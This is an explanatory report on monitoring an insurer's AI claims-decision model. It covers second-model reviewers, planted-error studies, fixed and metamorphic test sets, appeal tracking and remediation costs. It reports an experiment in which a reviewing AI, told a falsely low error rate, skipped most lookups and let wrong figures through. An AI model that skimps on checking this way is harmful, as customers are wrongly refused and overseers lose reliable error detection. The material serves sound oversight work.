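A second language model could check all 3,000 decisions a day instead of 50. Recent tests suggest that the best models find many errors, but results vary widely. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems caught 82% to 84% of planted errors, while two reviewers built on freely available models caught less than 3%. The better systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors.

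Combining reviewers helps if they miss different errors. Litvak's systems did to some extent, and together they caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A claims reviewer might similarly fail to notice that a refusal letter correctly quotes an exclusion but leaves out the clause that restores the cover.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out because people differ in background, whereas models trained on similar data are likely to make the same mistakes. Litvak's result shows that models don't share every error, but a single shared error could be enough to hide the insurer's fault. If the second model also reads a deposit as full payment, it can review all 3,000 claims every day for a year and still approve every refusal based on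 that misreading, however many other errors it catches.

A reviewing model also needs access to the relevant rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short programs, including some that broke only the conventions of a particular trade. One program divided an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days when the rule called for the actual number of days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on whether it could infer the convention from the code. Each experiment had only five programs, so the percentages are very rough, but the practical lesson, to give the reviewer the policy wording, is easy to apply.

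How much a reviewer checks can also depend on the error rate it is given for the first model. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model check financial briefs that another had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures. The reviewer could look up the official figures and was told how much time each lookup would take. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given the true rate, none of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it was given a rate of 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

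Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In a separate test, the reviewer was told nothing about the drafter's accuracy and checked every line. The insurer would therefore be safer leaving such figures out of the instructions than adding a warning. Lijo's experiment used one reviewing model, with the costs of errors and lookups written into its instructions, so other set-ups may behave differently.

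This evidence is incomplete because Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Suppose a second model catches 70% of the insurer's wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. After the update, it would flag 42 wrong decisions and 147 correct ones a day. Reviewing them all would take adjusters more than 31 hours of work a day. The office could review a few of the flagged claims alongside its random sample, but they shouldn't replace the sample, because only the random sample can expose errors the second model doesn't flag.

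### Repeating the same test after every change

All the checks so far detect a fault only after customers' claims have gone wrong. A fixed test set can reveal a fault before a new version decides any real claims, as long as the office knows the new version is coming.

The insurer could keep a test set of 200 old claims for which adjusters have agreed the right answers. If the faulty invoice layout appears in 1.5% of claims, a random set of 200 would contain three such claims on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. The total score would fall by only 1.5 points, which a manager might dismiss. Comparing the two versions' answers claim by claim would reveal much more. If three claims with the same layout switched from "pay" to "refuse", an adjuster could investigate them in half an hour. If the set included 20 claims in every common layout, the fault would be hard to miss.

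A language model's answers vary between runs, so the office should run each claim several times on both versions and compare how often the answer is "refuse".

Some tests don't require knowing the correct answer. Software engineers use metamorphic testing, which checks whether an expected relation between two results holds, and Huo and colleagues suggest it as a basis for testing agents. The insurer could submit a claim twice, the second time with the invoice total split into a deposit and a balance. If the model pays the original claim and refuses the altered one, at least one decision is wrong, whatever the policy covers. A similar test, which sent the same request through several channels, exposed the inconsistent decisions that Pandey reported.

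A supplier may change a model without notice, so the office should also run the set every night. It could use Chauvin and colleagues' cheap log-probability test to decide when to run the full set. An agent that saves and reuses lessons from earlier cases can change even when the supplier changes nothing, so each new lesson should count as a new version.

Fixed tests miss faults in situations that nobody included and faults in live data. For example, if the tests use stored repair estimates, correcting the tax error in the repair-price tool won't change the test results. Somebody also has to update the stored answers on the day a change in the law or the policy takes effect.

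### A written purpose with limits

Test sets and random reviews measure how well the system does its job, but not whether managers have given it a different one. The office needs a short written statement of purpose to check for that, for example: "The model decides household claims under £2,000. Nobody may use its output for pricing or fraud investigation."

The document should also contain limits that trigger a review automatically:

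- another department or program starts using the model's output
- flood claims exceed twice their share in the test set
- the refusal rate stays outside 10% to 14% for a week
- anyone proposes to review fewer than 50 claims a day

The last limit guards against the slow decline in checking that Vaughan's theory predicts. A manager who wants to cut the sample by a fifth has to compare the new size with the original and ask someone else to approve the cut.

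The limit on the refusal rate would have missed the insurer's fault, and a tighter limit would trigger an alert after every wet week. Limits on new uses are more reliable, because a new use either exists or doesn't, but they work only if someone notices the new use. To find new uses, the office could check once a month which programs and employees have opened the model's logs.

Huo and colleagues recommend deciding before launch which of an agent's actions a person must approve in advance, which a person reviews afterwards, and which need no review. Their checklist is advice, not the result of a trial. The case for writing down a system's purpose comes mainly from failures such as MCAS, where each change looked acceptable compared with the one before it.

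### Appeals

Few people appeal, so successful appeals badly understate the error rate, but a change in their number can still show that the rate has changed. At the claims office, successful appeals rise from one to four a day after the update. A CUSUM on those counts, with the same threshold of 5.5, would raise an alarm about three days after the rise begins. The random sample would take longer, because appeals can come from any of the 3,000 daily decisions.

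If customers take a month to appeal and the office takes another month to decide, a rise in successful appeals won't appear until about nine weeks after the update. Counting appeals as they arrive would remove the second month of delay, but the count would then include appeals that fail.

This works only if the share of wronged customers who appeal stays about the same. A clearer refusal letter would raise the count even without a new fault, and a confusing letter would hide a real fault, as Michigan's poor notices did. A new fault may also affect mostly people who don't appeal, such as those who don't read the letter's language well. The office can look for this by phoning a few randomly chosen customers whose claims it refused.

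Each appeal should link to the record of the decision it disputes. Huo and colleagues advise linking every user's report to the full record of what the agent did, and dealing first with frequent or costly problems.

### After a late discovery

Some faults will get past all these checks. Suppose the insurer has none of the checks in place and finds its invoice fault on day 180. The failures of earlier lookbacks suggest what order to do the work in, though nobody appears to have tested that order in a trial.

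The first job is to stop the harm or limit it. The insurer can do this without switching off the whole system, either by going back to the old version or by sending every claim with a deposit invoice to a clerk. Handling 45 such claims a day would take about seven and a half hours. The Australian jobseekers' case showed that limiting a system shouldn't wait for a complete explanation or final legal advice.

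On the same day, the office has to suspend its 90-day deletion rule, because each day of delay destroys the files of another 60 wrong decisions. It should also save the current instructions and settings, and ask the supplier to keep the faulty version available for tests.

The next step is to date the fault. With complete records, adjusters could examine 20 deposit invoices from the middle of the 180 days. If the model handled them properly, the fault began later; otherwise it had already begun. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the day in about eight rounds, or 160 reviews, if the fault began abruptly and never went away. But the insurer's records go back only to day 91, when the fault was already present, so the insurer would have to rely on the supplier's list of updates and the daily refusal counts in its own payments system.

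Only then can the office find everyone affected. It can search the files from days 91 to 180 for the invoice layout, which should turn up about 4,050 wrong decisions caused by the update. Another 2,700 wrong decisions date from the 60 days without files. If all of these were refusals, the office could write to everyone it refused in that period, about 24,300 people. It also has to trace where the wrong answers went next, such as the fraud department's list, next year's premiums and the training data for the next model.

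The search may miss a related fault, so adjusters should also review a random sample of the claims it didn't select. According to Lijo, with no errors in *k* reviews, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*k*. A sample of 300 with no errors would therefore put the rate among the remaining claims below about 1%, with the same confidence.

To correct the errors, the insurer must either inspect each claim or pay the whole group. Suppose the average claim is £500 and an inspection costs £180. Paying everyone without inspections costs less if fewer than 36% of the claims are invalid. This calculation slightly favours the insurer because it leaves out the months customers would wait for inspections.

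The final letters should tell customers what went wrong and what they will receive without having to apply. The office should also notify customers early, so that they keep photographs, receipts or an old pipe that the insurer may need. The law also sets deadlines for reporting some incidents to a regulator. Once the repairs are finished, the office should add the misread invoices to its test set.

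### Does checking consume the savings?

Managers often object that a system saves no time if somebody has to check it. This is largely true when people check every output. Lijo recalculated figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. With that review, even a perfect and instant model could make the work only 3.7 times faster, although OpenAI's announcement said that models are roughly 100 times faster than experts at these tasks.

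Staff under pressure may check less. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they did so when they were in a hurry or thought the task was unimportant. An organisation is better off deciding openly which outputs to leave unchecked.

Reviewing only a sample of claims preserves most of the savings. At ten minutes each, 50 reviews a day take eight hours and 20 minutes and cost £250 at £30 an hour. Deciding all 3,000 claims by hand would cost £15,000 a day, so the reviews use less than 2% of the labour saved.

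The benefit the insurer gets for £91,250 a year depends on how often faults occur and how soon it would have found them without the review. The table assumes that review detects a fault after nine days, unless stated otherwise, and that the errors stop once the fault is found.

| Situation | Errors avoided per year | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One fault a year, otherwise found after 150 days | 6,345 | £14 |
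| The same, but reviewers catch 60% of errors and need 14 days | 6,120 | £15 |
| One such fault every ten years | 635 | £144 |
| One fault a year, but complaints would reveal it in 12 days | 135 | £676 |
| One fault a year in an office with 60 claims a day | 127 | £719 |

The average claim is £500, so £14 or £15 per error is cheap if the insurer counts its customers' losses as well as its own. Even one fault every ten years could justify the reviews if wrongful refusals leave people in damp houses. The case for reviews is much weaker in the last two rows. Users who see errors at once already provide a fast check, and a small office needs almost as many reviews as a large one to notice the same rise. The small office could review ten claims a day and accept a delay of about six weeks.

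Checking every individual decision has to meet a stricter test. If a check takes ten minutes and always finds the error, it pays only when

error rate × cost of an undetected error > 10 minutes of work

At an error rate of 2%, checking a claim individually is worthwhile only if an undetected error would cost more than £250, the equivalent of 500 minutes of work. At 0.5%, the threshold rises to £1,000. The insurer should therefore check its most expensive claims one by one and sample the rest.

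A system's accuracy doesn't show how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

An organisation can sometimes stop checking individual outputs altogether. In Lijo's experiment, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong, and about 67 correct drafts in a row were enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate was lower. The drafting model produced 140 without an error, so the reviews could have stopped. That conclusion applies only to the model version and the kind of work that people checked, so the count has to restart after a provider update.
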